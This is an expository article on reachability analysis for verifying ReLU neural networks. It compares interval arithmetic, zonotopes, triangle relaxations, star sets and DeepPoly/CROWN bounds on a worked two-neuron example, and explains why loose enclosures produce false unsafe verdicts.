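# Loose bounds in neural network reachability analysis: linear relaxations, zonotopes and false unsafe verdicts

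## What does a reachability verifier compute, and what can it conclude?

Reachability analysis of neural networks is a family of methods for proving that a network never produces an unsafe output for any input in a given set. The name comes from software verification, where the question is whether a program can ever reach a bad state. Testing every input is impossible because the inputs are real numbers, so these methods compute the outputs for the whole input set at once and examine the resulting set. Computing that output set exactly takes too long for most networks of practical size, so verification programs (verifiers) compute a larger, simpler set that contains it. This larger set can include unsafe outputs that the network never produces, in which case the verifier fails to prove that a safe network is safe.

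The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 small networks from an early prototype, trained to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. The networks advise an aircraft whether to turn when another one is near. Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a wrong advisory at an input between the simulated ones. The same problem arises with a network that controls a car and must keep a safe distance, a use mentioned in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). It also arises with image classifiers, such as the traffic-sign detector in *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), whose answer should not change when the image changes very slightly.

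### The verification question

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network, that function is ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, though the last layer usually omits it. Each entry of a layer is a neuron, and a ReLU neuron is active when the number passed to its ReLU is positive and inactive otherwise.

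A verification query consists of a network f, an input set X and an unsafe set U of outputs. In one ACAS Xu property, X contains situations where another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the drone at high speed. The network scores each possible advisory, and the lowest score marks the best one. U contains every output in which "clear of conflict" scores lowest. For an image classifier, X might be all images within a small distance of one photograph, and U might be all outputs that rank a wrong label first.

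Write f(X) for the true output set, meaning all outputs that the network produces from inputs in X. The question, in the form that Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, give it, is whether

f(X) ∩ U = ∅.

If the intersection of f(X) and U is empty, the network is safe on X. Otherwise, at least one input x in X is a counterexample, meaning that f(x) is in U.

A network with two neurons is enough to show most of what can go wrong, and the later sections keep returning to this one. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1], and it computes

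h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1 − x2, y = ReLU(h1) + ReLU(h2).

Outputs y ≥ 2.6 are unsafe. We can find the true range of y by considering each of the four combinations of signs that h1 and h2 can have. In each case, both ReLUs are linear, so y is a linear function of the inputs.

| Signs | Output y | Largest value of y |
|---|---|---|
| h1 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |
| h1 ≥ 0, h2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| h1 ≤ 0, h2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2 |
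| h1 ≤ 0, h2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is always between 0 and 2. It equals 0 at the input (−1, 0) and 2 at (1, 0), and because the network is continuous, it takes every value in between. So the true range is [0, 2], and the network is safe with a margin of 0.6.

### Why exact answers are expensive

The table is a small example of complete verification, and the same procedure works for any ReLU network. For a fixed set of active neurons, the network is a linear function on a region bounded by linear inequalities. If linear inequalities also define the input set and the unsafe set, a linear-programming solver can quickly determine whether any input in that region produces an unsafe output.

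The difficulty is the number of regions. A neuron whose input stays positive over all of X acts as the identity, and one whose input stays negative always outputs zero, so neither adds a region. A neuron is unstable when its computed input range includes both negative and positive values, and each unstable neuron can double the number of regions. Both neurons in the example are unstable, which gives four regions. With n unstable neurons there can be up to 2^n regions. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so the bound would be about 10^90 if all of them were unstable.

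Many of those combinations never occur when the network has few inputs, because a low-dimensional input space can't be divided into that many regions. For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the number of regions grows no faster than n^(L·d), according to Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. Enumerating the regions is therefore manageable for a shallow network with two inputs but impractical for one that takes images as input. Froese, Grillo and colleagues also prove that enumeration is essentially the best possible worst-case method if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, which is the widely used assumption that 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, takes exponential time.

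3-SAT also supplies the basic hardness proof. It asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a formula, where each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or". Katz and colleagues showed how to turn such a formula into a ReLU network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a clause on r1, r2 and r3 becomes

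1 − ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3),

which equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1 and equals 0 if all of them are 0. The network adds up the clauses. If there are k of them, the output can reach k only when a single assignment satisfies them all, so anyone who could always decide reachability quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) closed two gaps in the original proof. First, the inputs are real numbers, and the part of the network meant to confine them to values near 0 or 1 let other values through. The paper replaced it with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Second, the proof did not fully show that the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. Katz and colleagues used the unsafe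 input as the certificate, without showing that one with a short description always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of active and inactive neurons, which lets linear programming find the input. Because the hard part is choosing which neurons are active, the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound.

Deciding whether X contains a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The complementary problem, deciding whether every input in X is safe, is coNP-complete, as Bollig explains. In practice, running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample, but complexity theorists do not expect every safe network to have a comparably short proof of its safety.

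Verification remains hard even for simple architectures. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, for any input set that contains an open region. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, studied very deep, narrow networks and found the problem NP-complete with one input and four neurons per layer.

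These are worst-case results, and real queries are often easier. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' exact solver, postpones case splits and avoids most of them. On one ACAS Xu property, its deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47 of 300 neurons. Even so, the networks are tiny by current standards, and proving that property for 41 of the 45 took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits. The solver ran out of time on the other four.

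### Enclosing the output set

To avoid this computation, verifiers usually compute an enclosure of f(X), a set Y that contains every possible output and usually some impossible ones. They do this one layer at a time. As Koller and colleagues describe it, a verifier computes a simple set that contains everything the first layer can produce from the input set, passes that set to the second layer, and continues to the output. As long as no step leaves out a reachable value, the final set contains f(X). The steps may add unreachable values, and an enclosure is tight if it adds few and loose if it adds many. The simple sets can be boxes, or shapes such as zonotopes, which can also represent how neurons vary together.

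Boxes lead to interval arithmetic, the cheapest method of all. It keeps two numbers per neuron, a lower and an upper bound. For a weighted sum, the lower bound combines the lower ends of the inputs with positive weights and the upper ends of those with negative weights, and the upper bound does the reverse. For a ReLU, the interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. On the two-neuron network this gives:

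- h1 = x1 + x2 lies between −1 − 1 = −2 and 1 + 1 = 2.
- h2 = x1 − x2 lies between −1 − 1 = −2 and 1 − (−1) = 2.
- ReLU(h1) and ReLU(h2) each lie in [0, 2].
- y, their sum, lies in [0 + 0, 2 + 2] = [0, 4].

The enclosure is twice as wide as the true range, and its upper part, from 2.6 to 4, consists of unsafe outputs.

Every interval before the last one is exact. The neurons h1 and h2 each take all values from −2 to 2. The error enters when the method adds their upper bounds, because two separate intervals don't capture the neurons' dependence on the same inputs. No single input attains both bounds, since h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1). Their sum is 2·x1, so it can never exceed 2. The pairs (h1, h2) that the network can produce fill the diamond |h1| + |h2| ≤ 2, which has an area of 8. Interval arithmetic replaces this diamond with the square around it, which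 has an area of 16, and all the impossible outputs above 2 come from one corner of that square.

### What the enclosure proves

If the unsafe outputs had started at 4.5, the interval [0, 4] would contain none of them. The true output set lies inside [0, 4], so it would contain none either, and even crude interval arithmetic would have proved safety. In general, if Y ∩ U is empty, then f(X) ∩ U is empty.

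An overlap between the enclosure and the unsafe set does not show whether the network is unsafe. With the threshold at 2.6, the enclosure [0, 4] touches the unsafe set even though the network is safe. The same enclosure also touches the unsafe set when the threshold is 1.5, but then the network is unsafe, because the input (1, 0) gives y = 2. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) calls the first case a false alarm, a violation of the specification that does not exist.

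A careful verifier therefore needs three verdicts. *Verified* means it has proved the property, for instance with an enclosure that does not intersect U. *Falsified* means it has found an actual input in X that the real network maps into U. Every other outcome, including a timeout, is *unknown*. Kaulen and colleagues report that in the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. When tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to produce a valid counterexample.

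A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe network safe, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. Interval arithmetic with proper rounding is sound but not complete, since extra time would not narrow [0, 4] to [0, 2]. Checking every combination of neuron states is complete. Branch and bound splits a query into smaller ones, bounds each, and splits the undecided ones again. It is also complete if it can keep splitting until every neuron state is fixed. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states that complete verifiers rely on branch and bound, which takes exponential time in the worst case, while incomplete verifiers solve a relaxed problem in polynomial time.

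A soundness proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the proof may not hold for the verifier as implemented. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers for speed and monitored the accumulated error, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

Soundness in this sense also puts no limit on false unsafe verdicts, which report a violation that no input in the set can produce. Some authors, including Katz and colleagues, use the word more strictly and require every reported violation to be real as well. Under the weaker definition, a program that reported "unsafe" whenever its enclosure touched U would count as sound. It would give a false unsafe verdict on the two-neuron network if it used interval arithmetic.

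## How does a zonotope pass through a ReLU layer?

Interval arithmetic loses the dependence between h1 and h2. A zonotope is a slightly richer shape that keeps it. It consists of all points

c + e1·g1 + e2·g2 + … + eq·gq, with every ei between −1 and 1.

The vector c is the centre, the vectors g1, …, gq are the generators, and the numbers e1, …, eq are the factors. Verifiers store the generators as the columns of a matrix G, so the pair (c, G) describes the set. You can reach any point in the set by starting at the centre and moving along each generator, forwards or backwards, by at most its full length. Koller and colleagues picture the set as the "shadow" of a q-dimensional cube. In the plane, a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long.

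A box is a zonotope whose generators are parallel to the axes, so zonotopes can represent the usual input sets exactly. For the two-neuron network, the centre is (0, 0) and the generators are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so e1 = x1 and e2 = x2.

Each coordinate of a zonotope is a constant plus a weighted sum of the factors. Its range extends above and below the constant by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Different coordinates can share factors, which *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) identifies as the advantage over intervals.

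### Affine layers

Applying a layer's weight matrix W and bias b to every point of a zonotope gives

W(c + Ge) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)e,

where e is the vector of factors. The new set is again a zonotope, with centre Wc + b and generator matrix WG. This step is exact, and every factor keeps its meaning.

In the two-neuron network, the equations h1 = e1 + e2 and h2 = e1 − e2 describe the diamond of possible (h1, h2) pairs exactly. If the network had no ReLUs and returned h1 + h2, the zonotope would give 2·e1, which has the exact range [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic would give [−4, 4].

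*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which a zonotope proves a property that a box cannot. The inputs are the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the property is that 2·x1 − x2 never falls below −2. The smallest box around the points gives a lower bound of −3, because it also contains the point (0, 3), which is not one of the inputs. A zonotope with three generators also contains extra points, but its lower bound is −2, which is enough to prove the property.

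### The ReLU step

Before applying a ReLU, the verifier computes the range [l, u] of its input x from the zonotope. If l ≥ 0, the neuron's row stays the same, and if u ≤ 0, the row becomes zero. Both results are exact. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. The ReLU's graph then bends at zero, inside the range, and no weighted sum of the existing factors can represent that bend. The verifier therefore approximates the ReLU with a line λx and adds an error term large enough to cover the difference between them.

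To find the best line, pick a slope λ between 0 and 1 and consider the gap ReLU(x) − λx:

- For negative x, the gap is −λx. It shrinks from −λl at x = l to 0 at x = 0.
- For positive x, the gap is (1 − λ)x. It grows from 0 at x = 0 to (1 − λ)u at x = u.

The gap therefore always lies between 0 and max(−λl, (1 − λ)u). Raising λ increases −λl and decreases (1 − λ)u, so the maximum is smallest when the two are equal. Solving −λl = (1 − λ)u gives

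λ = u/(u − l),

and the gap then runs from 0 to −ul/(u − l). Half of that width is μ = −ul/(2(u − l)), which serves as both the midpoint of the gap and the largest deviation from the midpoint. For every x in [l, u] there is thus some number e_new between −1 and 1 with

ReLU(x) = λx + μ + μ·e_new.

In the zonotope, the verifier multiplies the neuron's row by λ, adds μ to its centre, and appends one new generator, which has μ in this neuron's coordinate and zero in all others. The new generator's factor accounts for the error from approximating the bent ReLU with a straight line. Setting λ = 0 would give the range [0, u] with no link to the inputs, as interval arithmetic does.

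The enclosure is a parallelogram when the ReLU's output y is plotted against its input x. Its vertical sides have length 2μ and are u − l apart, so its area is 2μ(u − l) = |l|·u. The triangle relaxation, the tightest convex region that contains the graph, has corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) and exactly half that area, |l|·u/2. The excess consists of two triangles, one below y = 0 and one below y = x, which no ReLU output can reach because it is never negative and never less than the input. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, remove both triangles by adding the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. The constrained set is generally no longer a zonotope, so they have to solve linear programs to obtain bounds.

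Singh and colleagues reached the same slope by minimising the area of the parallelogram. This local criterion is applied to each neuron separately and does not account for what the later layers do with the result. They considered minimising the volume of the whole output zonotope, but found that it took too much computation and that the neurons could no longer be handled one at a time. Smooth activation functions need only a different slope and error term. For tanh, *From Points to Sets* (2026) uses the slope of the chord between the two ends of the input range.

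### The two-neuron network again

Both hidden neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = 2/4 = 1/2 and μ = 4/8 = 1/2. The enclosures are

- ReLU(h1): 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e3
- ReLU(h2): 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e4

and the output layer adds them:

y = 1 + x1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4.

The two x2 terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The remaining weights add up to 2, so y lies in [−1, 3].

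The upper bound has dropped from 4 to 3, but the unsafe outputs begin at 2.6, so the verdict is still *unknown*. The lower bound has fallen from 0 to −1 because each parallelogram extends below zero on its left side, even though the output is a sum of two ReLUs and can't be negative. Since the interval [0, 4] and the zonotope's [−1, 3] both contain every possible output, a verifier that computes both may use their intersection, [0, 3]. Using the same slope λ for both neurons can't give both ends of that intersection, because the upper bound is lowest at λ = 1/2 and the lower bound is highest at λ = 0.

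The remaining error comes from e3 and e4, which vary independently in the zonotope but are determined by the inputs in the network. Because ReLU(h) = h/2 + |h|/2, their true values are e3 = |h1| − 1 and e4 = |h2| − 1. On the diamond |h1| + |h2| ≤ 2, their sum is never positive, so y never exceeds 1 + x1 and its maximum is 2. The bound of 3 requires e3 = e4 = 1, which no input produces. The zonotope keeps the dependence between h1 and h2 through the affine step but loses part of it at the ReLU step, because each ReLU gets an independent error term.

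Fewer unstable neurons mean fewer of these errors. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses a network with the same weights but inputs between 0 and 1. The ReLU leaves h1 unchanged because it lies in [0, 2], so only h2, in [−1, 1], needs a new generator. The formula gives μ = 1/4 and an output range of [0, 2.5], against a true range of [0, 2]. The paper's example instead uses 1/2 for both the offset and the error radius, which gives [0, 3], a valid range but wider than necessary.

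### Testing for an unsafe half-space

At the output, the verifier has to decide whether the zonotope touches the unsafe set. When one linear inequality a·y ≤ b defines that set, the test is a single formula. The smallest value of a·y over the zonotope is

a·c − (|a·g1| + … + |a·gq|),

because every factor can independently take whichever sign lowers the sum. If this minimum is greater than b, the zonotope contains no unsafe output and the property holds.

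In the running example, the unsafe outputs y ≥ 2.6 can be written as −y ≤ −2.6. The smallest value of −y is −1 − 2 = −3, which is not greater than −2.6, so the test fails. If the unsafe outputs began at 3.5, the test would succeed because −3 is greater than −3.5, but interval arithmetic would still fail because its upper bound is 4.

The formula is also useful for comparing outputs. To show that a classifier scores label A above label B, the verifier bounds the difference between the two scores, and any factor with the same weight in both cancels.

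The unsafe set is often an intersection of several half-spaces. Koller and colleagues apply the formula to each inequality and report safety if at least one of them fails throughout the zonotope. For the ACAS Xu property on "clear of conflict", the test proves safety if one particular other advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict" throughout the zonotope. The test is inconclusive if different advisories score lower in different parts of the zonotope, even when the zonotope contains no unsafe point. For a single half-space, the test is exact for the zonotope, though not for the network.

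### From AI2 to DeepZ

Two other fields used zonotopes before neural network verification did. In control theory, Antoine Girard used them in 2005 to compute the reachable states of uncertain linear systems, and Koller and colleagues take their definition of a zonotope from him. In program analysis, as Debbas and colleagues note, zonotopes proved effective at tracking uncertainties and rounding errors. Gehr and colleagues brought them from program analysis to neural networks with AI2, a verifier based on abstract interpretation. Abstract interpretation is a general theory of analysing programs by computing with simple sets that contain all possible values.

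AI2 processed one neuron at a time, without the ReLU formula above. It cut the zonotope in two at h = 0, set the neuron's coordinate to zero in the negative part, and enclosed both parts in a new zonotope. A zonotope cut by a plane is usually not a zonotope, so the cutting step already added points, and the joining step could add more. Even so, AI2 proved robustness properties for convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons. On fully connected networks with at least 1,200 neurons, it took minutes where Reluplex took hours. AI2 was faster partly because it is an incomplete method and can leave a query undecided, whereas Reluplex is complete.

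Singh and colleagues considered AI2's joining step slow and imprecise, so they replaced it with the minimal-area formula in their verifier DeepZ. The formula's running time grows only linearly with the number of factors. On a small fully connected image classifier, DeepZ was faster and considerably more precise than AI2. It matched the precision of Fast-Lin, a verifier based on linear bounds, and ran up to 2.5 times faster. On a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, it proved 97% of the robustness properties, in 133 seconds on average, when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. That network had been trained to resist such changes, so the figure does not apply to ordinary networks.

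DeepZ also accounts for the rounding errors that weakened Reluplex's guarantee. It stores each coefficient as a tiny interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the enclosure remains valid in floating-point arithmetic.

### Cost and the growth in generators

For layers of at most n neurons and a zonotope with q generators, the slowest operation is the product WG, which takes on the order of n²·q steps. Computing the ranges takes n·q steps, and finding the slopes and errors takes n. Over κ layers, *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) gives a total of O(n²·q·κ). Running the network on one input takes about n² steps per layer, so propagating a zonotope takes roughly as long as running the network once for the centre and once for each generator. This is fast enough to repeat during training, and *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for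 Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) does so in every iteration, with the same time complexity per propagation.

The number of generators, q, grows because each unstable neuron adds one that all later layers must process. An ACAS Xu network can add at most 300, which is harmless. In a deep network whose neurons are all unstable, q approaches n·κ, and the total computation approaches the order of n³·κ². That is still far below the 2^(n·κ) cases that exact enumeration could face, but it is a lot of computation when layers are wide. Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ slowed down as they enlarged the input set, since more neurons became unstable.

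Order reduction limits this growth. The order of a zonotope is its number of generators divided by its dimension. When the order exceeds a chosen limit, the verifier replaces the zonotope with a larger one with fewer generators, which makes the analysis faster but the bounds looser.

The simplest way to reduce the number of generators is to replace some of them with a box. In *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff score each generator by adding up the absolute values of its entries and subtracting the largest one. The score is zero for a generator parallel to an axis, which a box can represent exactly, and large for a long diagonal one. The verifier boxes the generators with the smallest scores, adding up their absolute values in each coordinate to get the box's half-width there. In the paper's tests on random low-dimensional zonotopes, boxing all the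 generators produced sets with one to two times the original volume on average. Exhaustive searches for a better shape gave tighter results, but their running time grew exponentially with the dimension.

Another way is absorption, which keeps some generators and lengthens them until they cover the ones it removes. The two-neuron network shows how much the choice can matter. After the ReLU layer its zonotope has the centre (0.5, 0.5) and four generators,

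(0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5).

Suppose only two generators may remain. Boxing all four gives (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5), and the range of y after the output layer grows from [−1, 3] to [−2, 4]. Absorption can instead keep the two diagonal generators and write the other two as combinations of them, with coefficients of ±1/2. Doubling the diagonals to (1, 1) and (1, −1) therefore covers all four generators, and the output range stays at [−1, 3].

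Boxing did badly because of the generator (0.5, −0.5). The output layer adds the two coordinates, so this generator contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Once inside a box, its entries count separately and contribute 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is the whole increase in the radius from 2 to 3. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, turn this observation into a general rule. For a generator g and the matrix M of the next step, they measure the cost of boxing as

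‖ |M|·|g| ‖₁ − ‖ M·g ‖₁,

where the bars take absolute values entry by entry and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. They compute a similar cost for absorption, then choose the cheaper option for each generator separately.

Krsmanović and colleagues observe that absorption works well while the kept generators are close to perpendicular, but loses more precision as repeated steps skew them. Repeated boxing also loses precision, through the wrapping effect, in which each step tilts the box and the next reduction must enclose it in a larger upright box. On eleven scenarios with nonlinear dynamical systems, their combined method was tighter than the best of four standard methods in almost every case and took about 10% longer on average. It did worse on two groups of benchmarks, where its prediction of the next step was inaccurate. They name neural network verification as another use but do not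 test it.

A low limit on the order can make the result much looser. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) passes zonotopes repeatedly through eight-layer networks, using each output set as the next input set and reducing it with Girard's boxing method each time. After 20 rounds, the enclosure was about ten times smaller with a maximum order of 200 than with 20. Raising the limit from 100 to 200 made little difference, so most of the remaining looseness must come from the ReLU steps and other sources of error.

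### Why zonotopes suit GPUs

Every operation in this section is a matrix product, a sum of absolute values or a simple formula applied to each neuron. A graphics processor (GPU) can run these in parallel on large arrays, and can process many input sets at once if their centres and generator matrices are stacked. Methods that call a linear-programming solver for each bound are harder to parallelise.

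Koller and colleagues measured the gain from processing batches of subproblems on a GPU in CORA, a MATLAB toolbox for reachability analysis. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, a CPU working on one subproblem at a time took up to 40.1 seconds per query and solved 95.7% of queries. A laptop GPU working on 1,024 subproblems at a time took up to 6.9 seconds and solved 99.5%. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, the maximum time fell from 14.7 seconds to 1.5, and the share of solved queries rose from 83.1% to 89.2%. The hardware and batch size changed together, so the comparison does not separate their effects. Batches of 128 gave most of the reduction in maximum time, taking up to 7.3 seconds on ACAS Xu and 2.0 seconds on the sentence classifiers. CORA still used batches of zonotopes on a GPU when it entered the 2026 competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition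 (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

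## How do other linear relaxations bound a ReLU, and what do they cost?

The triangle relaxation cuts away the half of the zonotope's parallelogram that no ReLU output can reach. For an unstable ReLU with input x in [l, u] and output a, three inequalities define it:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The first two hold for every ReLU. The third is the chord, the straight line between the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph is convex, so it never rises above its chord. The three lines enclose the smallest convex region that contains the graph, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

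Finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than the original verification problem (*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, 2020), so most methods relax one neuron at a time.

### Linear programs over the triangles

The triangle's inequalities are linear, and so are the equations of the affine layers and the limits on the inputs. A linear-programming solver can therefore find the largest and smallest output that satisfies all of them. In the two-neuron network both hidden neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so each chord is a ≤ h/2 + 1. Adding the two chords gives

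a1 + a2 ≤ (h1 + h2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2,

which is at most 3. The solver does reach 3, for example at the input (1, 0) with a1 = a2 = 1.5, although the real network has a1 = a2 = 1 there. The smallest value is 0, because neither a1 nor a2 can be negative. The triangles thus give the range [0, 3]. Its lower end is exact, whereas the zonotope's was −1, but its upper end is the same as the zonotope's and still above the threshold of 2.6.

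The verifier needs l and u for every neuron before it can write down the triangles. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, obtains rough ranges from interval arithmetic and then solves two linear programs per neuron, one for its minimum and one for its maximum. The narrower ranges give smaller triangles, which may narrow the ranges again, so it can be worth repeating the process.

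Ehlers also adds the description of a counterexample to the constraints, and on the two-neuron network this is enough to prove safety. Suppose that y ≥ 2.6. Since y is at most x1 + 2, a counterexample needs x1 ≥ 0.6. Then neither h1 nor h2 can fall below 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and their ranges shrink from [−2, 2] to [−0.4, 2]. The new chords are a ≤ (5/6)(h + 0.4), and they add up to

y ≤ (5/6)(2·x1 + 0.8) ≤ 2.34.

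No point satisfies both this and y ≥ 2.6, so there is no counterexample. Further rounds would settle any threshold above 2 on this network, but that isn't guaranteed for larger networks. The narrowed ranges also hold only for inputs that might violate this property, so the verifier has to compute them again for each new property.

The main obstacle is the number of linear programs. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) bounds image classifiers during training. Doing this directly would require solving a linear program for every image and every wrong label, each with a variable for every activation in the network, so the paper uses the dual problem instead. Every linear minimisation problem has a dual maximisation problem, and any feasible point of the dual gives a lower bound on the original minimum. A verifier can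 therefore pick a reasonable feasible point and skip the optimisation.

Wong and Kolter found that the dual of the triangle program has almost the same form as backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients in training. One such pass gives a bound without a solver. The dual has one free parameter between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron, and they set it to u/(u − l), the zonotope's slope λ. This makes the method fast but loses the triangle's extra tightness. Salman and colleagues show that the resulting bounds equal those of Fast-Lin, and therefore DeepZ's. On the two-neuron network, the range is again [−1, 3].

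### Star sets

A star set stores the same constraints as part of the set itself. It consists of all points

c + α1·v1 + α2·v2 + … + αq·vq

whose variables α1, …, αq satisfy a given list of linear inequalities. A zonotope is the special case where the list only says that each variable lies between −1 and 1. An affine layer changes c and the vectors but leaves the inequalities alone, so this step is exact and needs no solver. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier adds a new variable for the neuron's output, along with the three triangle inequalities.

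After the hidden layer of the two-neuron network, the star set has the variables x1, x2, a1 and a2. Its inequalities are the limits on x1 and x2, plus three inequalities for each neuron. The output layer then sets y = a1 + a2. With a zonotope, the verifier could compute the range of y by adding absolute values, because the variables are independent. The star set's inequalities link its variables, so the verifier has to solve linear programs instead, which again give [0, 3].

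Star sets also help when several inequalities define the unsafe set. The verifier adds all the inequalities to the star set's constraints and solves one linear program to see whether any point satisfies them all, whereas the zonotope test checks each half-space separately.

*NNV*, a MATLAB toolbox by Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), uses star sets to analyze both neural networks and the systems they control. It solves fewer linear programs by first estimating each neuron's range from the ranges of the star set's variables alone. On one ACAS Xu property, its approximate star method proved 29 of 45 networks safe, while its zonotope method proved only 2. NNV also has an exact method, which splits the star set at unstable neurons instead of relaxing them.

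### DeepPoly and CROWN

Two other methods, CROWN and DeepPoly, drop one of the triangle's lower sides and so don't need a solver. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), and Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). The methods come from different research traditions, but Salman and colleagues report that they produce the same bounds and that DeepPoly also accounts for floating-point rounding.

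Each unstable ReLU gets one upper line and one lower line:

λx ≤ a ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with λ between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the chord. The lower line is y = λx, which is valid for any λ in [0, 1] because λx is at most x when x is positive and at most 0 when x is negative. The triangle uses the lines for λ = 0 and λ = 1 together, whereas DeepPoly and CROWN use only one lower line. The zonotope fixes λ at u/(u − l), the slope of the chord, so its two lines are parallel.

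CROWN picks the slope that leaves the least area between the lower line and the ReLU's graph. To the left of zero this area is a triangle of size λl²/2, and to the right it is one of size (1 − λ)u²/2. Their sum changes linearly with λ, so the minimum is always at one end:

- If u ≥ |l|, the slope is 1, which treats the neuron as mostly active.
- If u < |l|, the slope is 0, which treats it as mostly inactive.

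On large ReLU networks, Zhang and colleagues used this rule to certify input changes up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin could, in roughly twice the time.

Two lines are also enough to bound a smooth activation function. For tanh over a range that includes zero, CROWN draws the upper line from the left end of the curve to a tangent point on the right, which it finds by binary search. It draws the lower line the same way, from the right end to a tangent point on the left. Such bounds can still be loose. *A Tale of Two Approximations* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two small hidden layers of sigmoid neurons, in which an output with a true range of [0.127, 0.392] gets the bounds [0.039, 0.495], an interval 72% wider than the true range.

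### Back-substitution, step by step

These lines bound a neuron's output in terms of its own input. Back-substitution turns them into a bound on the network's output in terms of the network's inputs. The verifier computes an upper bound as follows.

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU output with a line: its upper line if its coefficient is positive, its lower line if the coefficient is negative.
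3. Replace each ReLU input with the weighted sum that defines it, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier layer. The signs that matter are those of the collected coefficients, which may differ from the signs of the network's weights.
5. When only the network's inputs remain, set each one to whichever end of its range makes the expression largest.

A lower bound uses the opposite lines in step 2 and the opposite ends in step 5. The last step can be computed directly, because the largest value of w·x + d over a box with centre x₀ that extends by ε along each axis is w·x₀ + ε‖w‖₁ + d.

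On the two-neuron network, the upper bound starts from y = a1 + a2. Both coefficients are positive, so both outputs get their upper lines:

y ≤ (h1/2 + 1) + (h2/2 + 1) = h1/2 + h2/2 + 2.

Replacing h1 and h2 gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

x2 cancels, as it does with the zonotope. If the verifier had stopped one line earlier and substituted the ranges of h1 and h2, it would have obtained 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which is the interval bound.

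For the lower bound, both outputs get their lower lines:

y ≥ λh1 + λh2 = 2λ·x1 ≥ −2λ.

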